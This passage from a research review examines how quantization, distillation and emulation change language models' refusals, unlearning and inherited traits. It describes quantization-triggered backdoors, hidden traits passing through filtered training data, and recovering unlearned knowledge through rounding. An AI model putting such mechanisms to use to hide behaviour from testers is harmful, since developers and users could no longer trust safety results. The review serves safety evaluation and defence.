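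Kadadekar also looked at the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true in the versions that still refused, so it didn't help identify those that had lost refusals. Versions that lost refusals tended to begin their remaining ones in more varied ways. A score based on such features was cruder but worked better, flagging all ten versions in the table and clearing 23 of the 45. Kadadekar calibrated it on the same 45 versions, though, so it could do worse on others.

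The size of the largest falls is uncertain. Using the AI judge's labels, the biggest change in any GPTQ version was 51 points rather than 68, and the biggest in any Q3_K_S version was 8.18, which would put the Q3_K_S row below the ten-point line. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and its labels did not change the category of any of the ten versions. No human checked the labels, and the audit did not cover larger models, languages other than English or multi-turn conversations.

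Software may also explain part of the gap between formats. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ versions with other libraries, but used only one baseline per model, so some versions were probably compared with a baseline that ran on different software. Two versions of Llama 3.2 1B gained eight points in quality score, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause. A difference in settings could have contributed to that rise and to some of the lost refusals.

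### Why other studies disagree

Prasad and Pal (2026) reported much more reassuring results the same month in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures. Six AI models judged about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils) stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

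Higher temperature made answers less stable. At temperature one, the measured rate of flipped decisions reached 53.0% in the worst case, though average attack success changed only modestly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects, although Prasad and Pal had suspected that the two would amplify each other.

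Both this study and Kadadekar's used 4-bit AWQ, so that choice cannot explain the difference. Model size probably explains some of it. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that quantization raised attack success on two benchmarks by 4.4 and 3.0 points in a 7-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 0.7 and 2.0 points in a 13-billion-parameter model. These results cover only one model of each size, and Prasad and Pal's results suggest that the strength of the original safety training also matters.

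Some quantization methods retrain the model as well as rounding its weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-resafe* that all four quantization methods they tried made Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B less safe. The original Llama 2 fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization with ordinary chat text as calibration data, it fulfilled between 16.9% and 42.3% with the three methods that involve retraining. At 8 bits, the range was almost as high, from 15.1% to 41.7%. If rounding were the main cause, 8-bit quantization should have done far less damage, because its grid is sixteen times finer. The retraining is a likelier cause, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

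The choice of data strongly affected these methods, and harmful examples in the calibration set pushed their 4-bit attack success rates above 70%. AWQ, which involves no retraining, did less damage, raising Llama 2's attack success rate from 29.8% to 37.1% at a temperature of 0.95.

The language of the prompts is another reason results conflict. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, applied five methods to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. With GPTQ, the share of safe replies to harmful requests changed by less than five percentage points in English, but fell by about seven or eight points in Korean and by up to 16.5 in Arabic.

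Some quantized models are broken. Al Hakim and colleagues found that SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, made Gemma 7B produce irrelevant or meaningless text, and Kaya discarded a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5 3B that had failed. A quality check would easily find such models, but including them in a study's averages would make quantization look more harmful than it usually is.

Servers can quantize the key–value cache as well as the weights. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the server does not have to recompute them, and many services store it at low precision. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no bit width that was safe for all of them. Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of a set of harmful requests with a 16-bit cache and 71.6% with a 3-bit one, but only 13.4% with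 a 2-bit one. DeepSeek 7B's refusal rate fell from 51.9% at 16 bits to 32.8% at 3 bits, while Llama 3.1 8B refused more often at 3 bits than at 16.

With a 4-bit cache, DeepSeek 7B complied with 13.3% of the requests it had originally refused. Its overall refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points because new refusals of other requests offset most of that loss.

### The effect of a particular rounding error

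Kaya's study, from November 2026, offers the best explanation so far of why versions with the same number of bits behave differently. A 4-bit version changes the original weights W by a rounding error

E = Q(W) − W.

If refusals are simply fragile, any error of this size should affect them similarly. Kaya tested this by making copies with equally large errors of other kinds. Some had the same errors in shuffled order, some had random noise, and one had the same errors with their signs reversed (W − E).

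The study covered three models with three to four billion parameters and found two significant shifts, in opposite directions. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of prompts written to get around its refusals, and the 4-bit version complied with 34.8%. After quantization, Qwen2.5 3B continued harmful replies that had already begun 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The shuffled and random errors changed the two rates by about one percentage point or less on average. The mirrored errors moved both models in the opposite direction to real quantization, though neither reversal was significant by itself.

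Kaya then scaled the real error up and down, using weights W + aE for several values of a. The effect grew roughly in proportion to a. Half the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed how well it predicted ordinary text, so a check on prediction quality would probably have missed the shift.

4-bit rounding does not seem to consistently raise or lower refusals. Each version has its own rounding error, which can make the model more compliant, less compliant or neither. Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either model. AWQ shifted Qwen nearly as much as the default format did but had little effect on Llama 3.2 3B, although the refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ version of the same Llama model had fallen by 22.7 points. The two studies used different prompts and different software to make their versions, and either could explain the different Llama results.

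The less compliant Llama was not clearly safer, because it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased like attempts to get round its safeguards. The results come from small models at temperature zero, and six random copies per model give only a rough idea of an average error's effect. The estimates also depend on who judges the replies. Human labels, all Kaya's own, gave a shift of 19.4 points for Qwen instead of 6.2, with a wide margin of error.

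### How rounding can undo unlearning

The effect of rounding on unlearning is easier to explain. Developers who want a model to forget something usually train it to do worse on that material while keeping its performance on everything else. They use low learning rates to avoid wider damage. Zhang and colleagues found that three common benchmarks use rates of at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. The unlearned weights therefore stay very close to the old ones.

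Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. On a grid with a step of 0.1, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. If the grid is sixteen times finer, with a step of 0.00625, the values round to 0.31875 and 0.3375, so nearly all of the change survives.

A small change can still survive on the coarse grid if it crosses the midpoint between two grid points. For example, a weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.02 crosses a midpoint one time in five, and smaller changes do so less often. Most weights in the quantized unlearned model are therefore the same as in a quantized copy of the original, which still has the knowledge.

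Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. With the methods that also protected general usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. In one case, unlearning reduced a model's score on a test of reproducing text from the books from 99.8 to 13.0. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised its score to 75.6, or 89% of the original model's 4-bit score, while at 8 bits it scored 12.4. On the news articles, the quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ preserved unlearning no better than simple rounding.

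A control model that had never been trained on the books scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits. Rounding therefore does not create the knowledge, and the unlearned model must still have had it in some form. Nearly identical weights may not be good enough, because a 4-bit copy can lose any property that depends on differences smaller than the grid's step, even though each weight stays close to its old value.

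Rounding may also erase safety training, which could partly explain lost refusals in some models. But losing safety training would make a model more compliant, and Kaya's 4-bit Llama became less compliant.

The obvious remedy is to make larger changes during unlearning. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted material. In the Harry Potter example, this lowered the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the 4-bit model's score on related material it was supposed to remember, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another unlearning method, the model's score on a trivia test fell to zero.

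A newer method seems to do less damage to what the model should retain. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which they merge into the model before rounding. This restriction lets them use learning rates of 0.0001 or more without ruining the model. On the Harry Potter test, the best 4-bit score for material the model should remember rose from 50.17 to 58.10 with one unlearning method. With another, a measure of privacy leakage moved from −25.68 to −5.86, where zero is ideal, and almost no forgotten text came back. They tested only Llama 2 7B, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on larger models.

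### Repairs and their cost

Other researchers try to restore refusals after quantization or protect them during it. Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, collects replies to the same prompts from the original and quantized models, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's replies. To save time and preserve usefulness, it updates only the weights that matter most for safety. It finds these by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the loss, a measure of how strongly that weight affects the model's replies.

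The repair takes little compute for a 7-billion-parameter model. In a test by Chen and colleagues on 4-bit Llama 2, updating 60% of the weights took 1.2 GPU-hours and reduced attack success from 42.2% to 1.8%. Updating all of them took 2.1 hours and reduced it to 1.6%, while updating 20% took half an hour but left it at 13.9%. Ordinary preference training of the same kind gave about the same safety in 3.8 to 9.6 hours, depending on the quantization method.

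Al Hakim and colleagues avoid retraining by keeping the weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4. Their main test kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of about 11.2 bits per weight. That saves only 30% of the memory, compared with 75% for full 4-bit quantization. Keeping 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. On Llama 3.1 8B, this 20% setting still reduced harmful replies on one benchmark, but accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell by 2.7 points.

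The repaired models were often safer than the originals. In Korean, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 15.2% of harmful requests at full precision and to 66.1% after the repair. Because the method changes the model's behaviour instead of just preserving it, the repaired version needs its own tests, including tests for unnecessary refusals.

Two further methods repair safety behaviour as part of quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) steers the quantized model towards the safety-trained model and away from the version before safety training. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines quantization with renewed safety training.

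### Do tests at full precision cover the shipped model?

Safety behaviour mostly survives 8-bit quantization, provided that no retraining is involved. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions showed a significant change in any rate after correction for multiple tests, the largest change Kadadekar found in Q8_0 was 2.6 points, and unlearning survived. The main contrary evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that 8-bit AWQ raised attack success by 5.7 points in both of their models at a temperature of 0.95. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit rounding also changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, though the overall rates stayed about the same.

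Safety results from the original model are not enough to judge a 4-bit version. Many 4-bit versions refuse as reliably as the original, but the number of bits, the quality scores and the internal measurements have all failed to identify which ones. Prasad and Pal, however, consider standard 4-bit quantization reasonable for models with strong safety training. That may well be right on average, but someone releasing a particular version needs safety results for that version.

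Testing whether quantization has changed a model's safety behaviour is inexpensive. Kadadekar's safety tests and the first judge's labelling took about 50 GPU-hours for 51 versions, or roughly an hour each, and the larger of the two machines cost $0.77 an hour to rent. Kaya recommends giving the same prompts to the original and the quantized version, with an 8-bit version as a baseline for how many verdicts change anyway. The evidence on language and temperature suggests testing in the languages users speak and sampling several replies to each prompt.

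A company that serves its own model can run these tests before release. The developer of an open-weight model does not control which versions other people make, so testing is up to whoever makes or uses them. Testing matters most when the original model comes from an untrusted source because, as Kaya notes, an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once someone quantizes it.

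## Distillation and what the student inherits

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Unlike quantization, which keeps a rounded version of every weight, it copies no weights, so the student resembles the teacher only as far as this training makes it. Developers mostly use distillation to make small, cheap models from large ones. For example, Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*.

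### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

In the fuller form of distillation, the student sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a typical loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KD.

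L_CE is the ordinary loss for learning from examples. It equals −log q(y|x), where x is a prompt, y is a reference answer from the training data, and q is the probability that the student gives to that answer. L_KD compares the student with the teacher:

L_KD = E[log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)],

where p is the teacher's probability and the average is over answers drawn from the teacher. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two models' probabilities match. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and Budathoki and colleagues used 0.5.

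In the weaker form, the student sees only text that the teacher has written, and trains on it with the ordinary loss. Averaged over many replies, that loss is

E[−log q(y|x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) measures how unpredictable the teacher is and does not depend on the student. With unlimited replies, the student would therefore be aiming at the same target as before. Text just reveals the target more slowly. If a teacher would answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, its probabilities give both figures at once, while a single reply gives one word. As Toner points out, "distillation" now often means simply prompting one model to write training data for another.

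Both losses are averages over a set of training prompts, and neither constrains what the student does with other kinds of prompt. On those, its behaviour depends on the weights it started with and on how it happens to generalise. Quantization, by contrast, carries over an approximate version of everything in the original, and emulation reproduces the original's steps.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

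A student may match its teacher only loosely, even on the task it trains for. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained over 4,000 models on images, sounds and, for a few very small language models, text. In their main experiments, the student had the same architecture and initial weights as the teacher, so it could in principle have reproduced the teacher exactly. On one set of images, students still disagreed with the teacher 15.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for control models trained without the teacher on the same data in a different order. Distillation had a clearer effect when the teacher had trained on distorted images, reducing disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%.

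The students' accuracy was a poor guide to how much they had learned from the teacher. In the experiment with distorted images, students that relied heavily on the teacher got 64.2% of answers right, and the controls got 64.0%. The best models got 65.7% after training with a dummy teacher that gave every answer the same probability. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation often helps in the same way as other methods of preventing overfitting, with little knowledge passing from teacher to student.

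The students disproportionately inherited the teacher's errors. In the same experiment, they agreed with the teacher about 12 percentage points more often than the controls did on images the teacher had misclassified, and the difference was much smaller on images it had classified correctly. The audio tests showed the same pattern.

This imbalance is to be expected, because the students also train on the true labels, which already push them towards the teacher's correct answers. The teacher's mistakes are therefore the main thing they can learn only from the teacher. The imbalance is still a problem, since a student can pick up a teacher's faults without becoming noticeably more accurate. In a further test, students copied a specific error that the researchers had put into a teacher. The sizes of these effects can't be assumed to hold for large language models, which are very different from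 small image and sound classifiers.

### Losing safety training on harmless data

Budathoki and colleagues studied how distillation affects students that had already been through their developers' safety training. The teachers had seven to nine billion parameters and the students two or three billion. The distillation data came from a standard set of about 15,000 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers.

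The study also varied whether students trained on plain text or with their usual chat template, the fixed markers that software places around a user's message and the model's reply. All students used the chat template when tested, as they would in normal use. The table shows attack success rates on two benchmarks. The last column is for students that trained on the same data without a teacher.

| Student | Benchmark | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
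|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

With the chat template, all three students became less safe on both benchmarks, and Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points. Much of this decline seems to come from further training in general, because training without a teacher reduced safety about as much for Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Llama's result on HarmBench is the clearest sign that distillation reduced safety further.

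Plain text protected the students better, but a developer who avoids the chat template gives up most of the improvement that distillation was meant to bring. Gemma's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template and only to 23.6 without it.

It is less clear why the template matters. Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different templates, and concluded that the student's is the main cause of the damage. Their figures don't fit that conclusion well. With a teacher, the large loss appeared only when both models used the chat template. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was then 51.4%, compared with 18.3% when only the student used it, which is slightly lower than when neither did. Yet without a teacher, the student's template was enough to cause a large loss, so perhaps a teacher that reads the text in a different format somehow limits the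 student's loss.

### Learning to refuse from a reasoning model

Distillation can also make a student safer. In deliberative alignment, a reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, reasons through the case in writing, and replies. Researchers then delete the rules, discard unsafe replies, and train a student on the remaining reasoning and answers. They hope the student will learn to apply the rules without being shown them.

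Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested distillation with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers wrote safer replies but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers could make a student less capable. Qwen2.5 14B's score on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by about half after it learned from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

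The students' failures were inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe reply produced safe ones more than half the time. On average, the student's activations were closer to those of the same model before distillation at the end of an unsafe reply than at the end of a safe one. This suggests that distillation added new reasoning without removing the student's old habits.

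Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose among the eight replies, always taking the one least like the old model. Attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. Scores also fell by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, a loss of usefulness that they call minimal but many developers would not. The reduction in attack success is still good evidence that part of the problem came from the student's earlier training, which a teacher's safety results would not have revealed.

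### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in *Nature* in 2026 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the remaining numbers. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

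Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. A simplified version goes like this. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

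ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this movement by Δ gives η|JΔ|², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, can move the student towards the teacher's trait but not away from it. If the two models start from different weights, J differs between them and the argument guarantees nothing. Most attempts to pass traits between such models failed, which suggested that a shared start was necessary.

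Blank and colleagues offer a more concrete account based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of values that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They computed the teacher's vector by taking its average activations under an instruction such as "You love cats" and subtracting its average activations under a neutral instruction. They computed the student's vector from the change in its activations during training. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers used to train the student, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the preference it had acquired.

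On this account, adding a "cat" vector makes the model more enthusiastic about cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to predict those numbers acquires a similar vector, and so becomes more enthusiastic about cats too. The account also helps predict which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and for four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) the vector could not make an untrained Qwen model prefer the animal. None of those four preferences passed to a student. They argue that traits do not pass between different models because the side effects are specific to each model. Steering another model, OLMo, with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written.

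### Does the student need the same starting point?

Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that it does not. They worked mainly with Pythia and OLMo, small models with many published versions that differ in starting weights, training data or data order. They trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and control students on numbers from teachers with no such preference. The table shows how many students came to prefer the animal more strongly than any control did, and the typical gain among those students.

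| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, far more often than chance would explain. Transfer between different models was usually weak, with some exceptions. For example, one student gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting weights and a different data order.

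A shared base model mattered less when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token. In these experiments, the student generated the text itself. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, it transferred more strongly than it did from a teacher built from the student's own base model.

"Subliminal" is a slightly misleading word for this second set of results. The text never mentioned bears, but the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear" throughout. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between a small Pythia teacher and a larger Pythia student. Filtering the text does little good if the probabilities still reveal the preference.

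Cloud and colleagues' mathematics is compatible with all of this, since it shows that a shared start is enough for a trait to pass from teacher to student, not that one is required. The 2026 results do contradict the inference, drawn from earlier failures, that a shared start is required. They are also a problem for Blank and colleagues' account, which was partly meant to explain why traits stay within one model.

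The two groups also disagree about training methods. Blank and colleagues found that traits transferred only when they used an adaptive optimizer, which scales the update to each weight separately, and trained a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer without either after raising the learning rate. They also found that the strength of a teacher's steering vector no longer predicted transfer after controlling for how strongly the teacher expressed the preference.

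Differences between the models may explain part of the conflict. Blank and colleagues used chat models with four to eight billion parameters, while most of Tang and colleagues' detailed tests used a 160-million-parameter model with no chat training. In Pythia models, the frequency of each number accounted for much of the effect. Random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%, and similar tests on larger chat models in earlier work found that most of the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues also caution that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students' language ability had begun to decline.

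Developers can no longer safely assume that the most common kind of distillation, from a large teacher to a much smaller student, won't pass on hidden traits, though the effect between models will probably often be small. This kind of distillation seemed safe because hidden traits were thought to pass only between models with the same starting weights, which models of such different sizes cannot share.

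### Related traits and later generations

Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait can miss other traits the student has acquired. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities and other things, and measured how the student's probability of naming each of 30 alternatives changed. A teacher told to prefer emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, a trait other than the teacher's increased the most. Every student shared a base model with its teacher, so the study did not test whether the pattern holds when the base models differ.

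Traits can also last through several rounds of distillation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a teacher trained to prefer owls wrote numbers used to train a student, which wrote numbers for the next student, and so on for ten generations. Each student started as a fresh copy of the same base model. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The base model itself never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers partly because most of those teachers' output passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain.

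They also found that the trait could be present without showing in the students' answers. When they removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. But an activation probe built from the teachers still detected a shift in the teachers' direction on every prompt. Adding the activation shift from one of these students to the base model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested only the students' answers in that setting would have concluded that the trait was gone.

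Most of these experiments use favourite animals and colours as the traits because they are harmless and easy to measure. The results show that filtering the training text is not enough to keep a student from inheriting a trait. They tell us much less about how often a student would inherit a dangerous trait in ordinary distillation, where the data are more varied and developers usually add further safety training.

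### Distilling a model after unlearning

Incomplete copying is useful when the original has something the copy should not. Unlearning usually suppresses an ability without removing it, so a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one fails to transfer much of the suppressed ability.

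Lee and colleagues began with an idealised case. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random weights, to match the oracle's outputs on both languages. Both came to match the oracle almost perfectly, so a test of outputs would hardly have distinguished them. But when the students and the oracle were trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the student with random weights took about as long as the oracle. The same thing happened with a model that had learned arithmetic and was supposed to forget multiplication and division.

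A developer does not normally have an oracle, so the practical version uses an unlearned model as the teacher:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model.
2. Create a student of the same size with random weights.
3. Train the student to match the unlearned model's probabilities on unlabelled training data.

Lee and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, and with each one the distilled student relearned the removed ability more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. The weakest result came from a teacher that had unlearned badly. It scored 62% on the arithmetic it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the arithmetic it was supposed to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

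Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ stands for the unlearned weights, N is random noise and β sets its scale. Here α is the amount of damage, not the weight in the distillation loss. At α = 0 the student is just the unlearned model, and at α = 1 nothing of the old weights remains. More damage made the removed ability slower to relearn and took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was about as resistant as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to classify all of it.

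Results were weaker on a more realistic task, in which Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Relearning became slower, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's original training. A developer with the full training data could probably do better. Developers who already plan to distil a model for efficiency could add an unlearning step first with little extra compute.

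A preference for owls can pass through lists of numbers, while a language fails to pass through direct imitation. This is most likely because the owl students already knew about owls and needed only a small change. A student with random weights would have to learn Korean from the beginning, and a teacher that has stopped producing Korean gives it very little to learn from. If this explanation is right, distillation is a reasonable way to remove knowledge but a poor way to remove an inclination, particularly if the student begins as a copy of the teacher. Rounding had nearly the opposite effect on unlearning, because it keeps the old weights and erases the small changes that unlearning made to them.

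### Copies made without permission

In 2026, American AI companies and officials began to argue that unauthorised distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are "unlikely to retain" the protections that American developers build in. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of Congress the same month that it had evidence that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

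In an April White House memorandum quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. This goes further than Anthropic's claim, since a copy could also lack safeguards simply because nobody transferred them. He also acknowledged that the copies do not fully replicate the originals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*.

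Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters to Chinese developers. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, that its contribution was unclear from public information, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. In September, a joint cybersecurity advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies may have evidence that Toner did not. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the White House memorandum as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress and especially its open-source models. This claim about US motives could be correct whether or not the copies are less safe.

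Whether distilled models are less safe depends partly on what counts as a safeguard. Anthropic's filters, monitoring and account bans belong to its serving system, and a student trained on Claude's replies has none of them. The same is true of every model that another company builds independently, so this is not very informative. The company that trains the student can add its own filters, but they are not included if it publishes the weights.

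Anthropic reports no test of whether the copy refuses what the original refuses. It reports that the three companies mainly sought coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Replies on those subjects would contain few refusals for a student to imitate. Just Security, a website on national security law and policy, says research suggests that distillation can erode safety training.

The published experiments support that only indirectly. Budathoki and colleagues' students lost some of their own safety training, which is different from failing to acquire the teacher's. Those students were also small and were trained on their teachers' probabilities, while customers of a commercial service generally get only text. Pathmanathan and Huang's work points the other way, since a company that wanted a safer model could include refusals and the reasoning behind them in the data it collects. Lee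 and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge missing from the teacher's outputs is hard to pass on to a student that starts from random weights. But a company's student has usually been trained on much of the internet already, and may have learned dangerous information that the teacher never output.

Anthropic's prediction is therefore plausible when a company collects only useful abilities and does little safety training of its own, but it needs testing for any particular model. Testers could start by giving the same harmful requests to Claude and to the suspected copy. A lower refusal rate in the copy would show that it is less safe, but to attribute the difference to distillation, testers would also need a version of the copy trained without Claude's replies, which only the company that built it could provide. They would also have to establish that the model is a copy at all, and watermarks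 in the teacher's text may help with that.

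## Emulation, hard-wired chips and analogue hardware

Emulation reproduces the steps of one machine on another, so it preserves far more of a model than distillation, which reproduces only some of its outputs. Analogue chips may tie a model to a single device, because the learned weights may work only on the device they were trained on. Chips with a model's weights built into their circuits are less tied to one device. They are digital, so every copy should behave alike, but nobody can change the weights after the chip is made.

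### Exact emulation

Any ordinary computer can emulate any other. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, trace this to Alan Turing's universal machine and explain that a digital computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that an algorithm describes. The clerks who computed a language model with pen and paper were emulating a chip in this sense. Emulators often work at the level of the instruction set, the list of operations that programs can use on a processor. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, calls the instruction set "the boundary between software and hardware".

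A short proof shows what exact emulation preserves. Suppose that the original machine moves from state s to state F(s, x) when it receives input x. The emulator has its own states, and a decoding rule D reads the original's state from the emulator's. The emulation is exact if, whenever the emulator is in a state e with D(e) = s and receives x, it later reaches a state e′ with

D(e′) = F(s, x).

The emulator may take thousands of its own steps to reproduce one step of the original machine. If the two machines start in matching states and receive the same inputs, they match after every step of the original. Anything defined on the sequence of states is then the same for both. For a language model, this includes every activation and logit and, given the same random draws, every refusal.

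Properties that depend on the physics below the instruction set do not carry over to an emulator, which can run at a different speed and draw a different amount of power. Speed can matter for safety because a person who approves each of a model's actions might keep up with a slow version but not a fast one. Emulation can also mean that a device is no longer the only one able to use its cryptographic key, since the key is a number that an emulator can hold too.

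### Why a program cannot rule out emulation

A program can never establish that it is running on a genuine chip, because it would pass all the same checks on an exact emulator. If the program records the result of a check in memory, that result is part of the sequence of states, so the emulator records the same one. Checking the time does not help, because the program reads the clock through an instruction, and the emulator can supply the value the original chip would have supplied. Real emulators have faults, so a program may sometimes discover that it is running on one.

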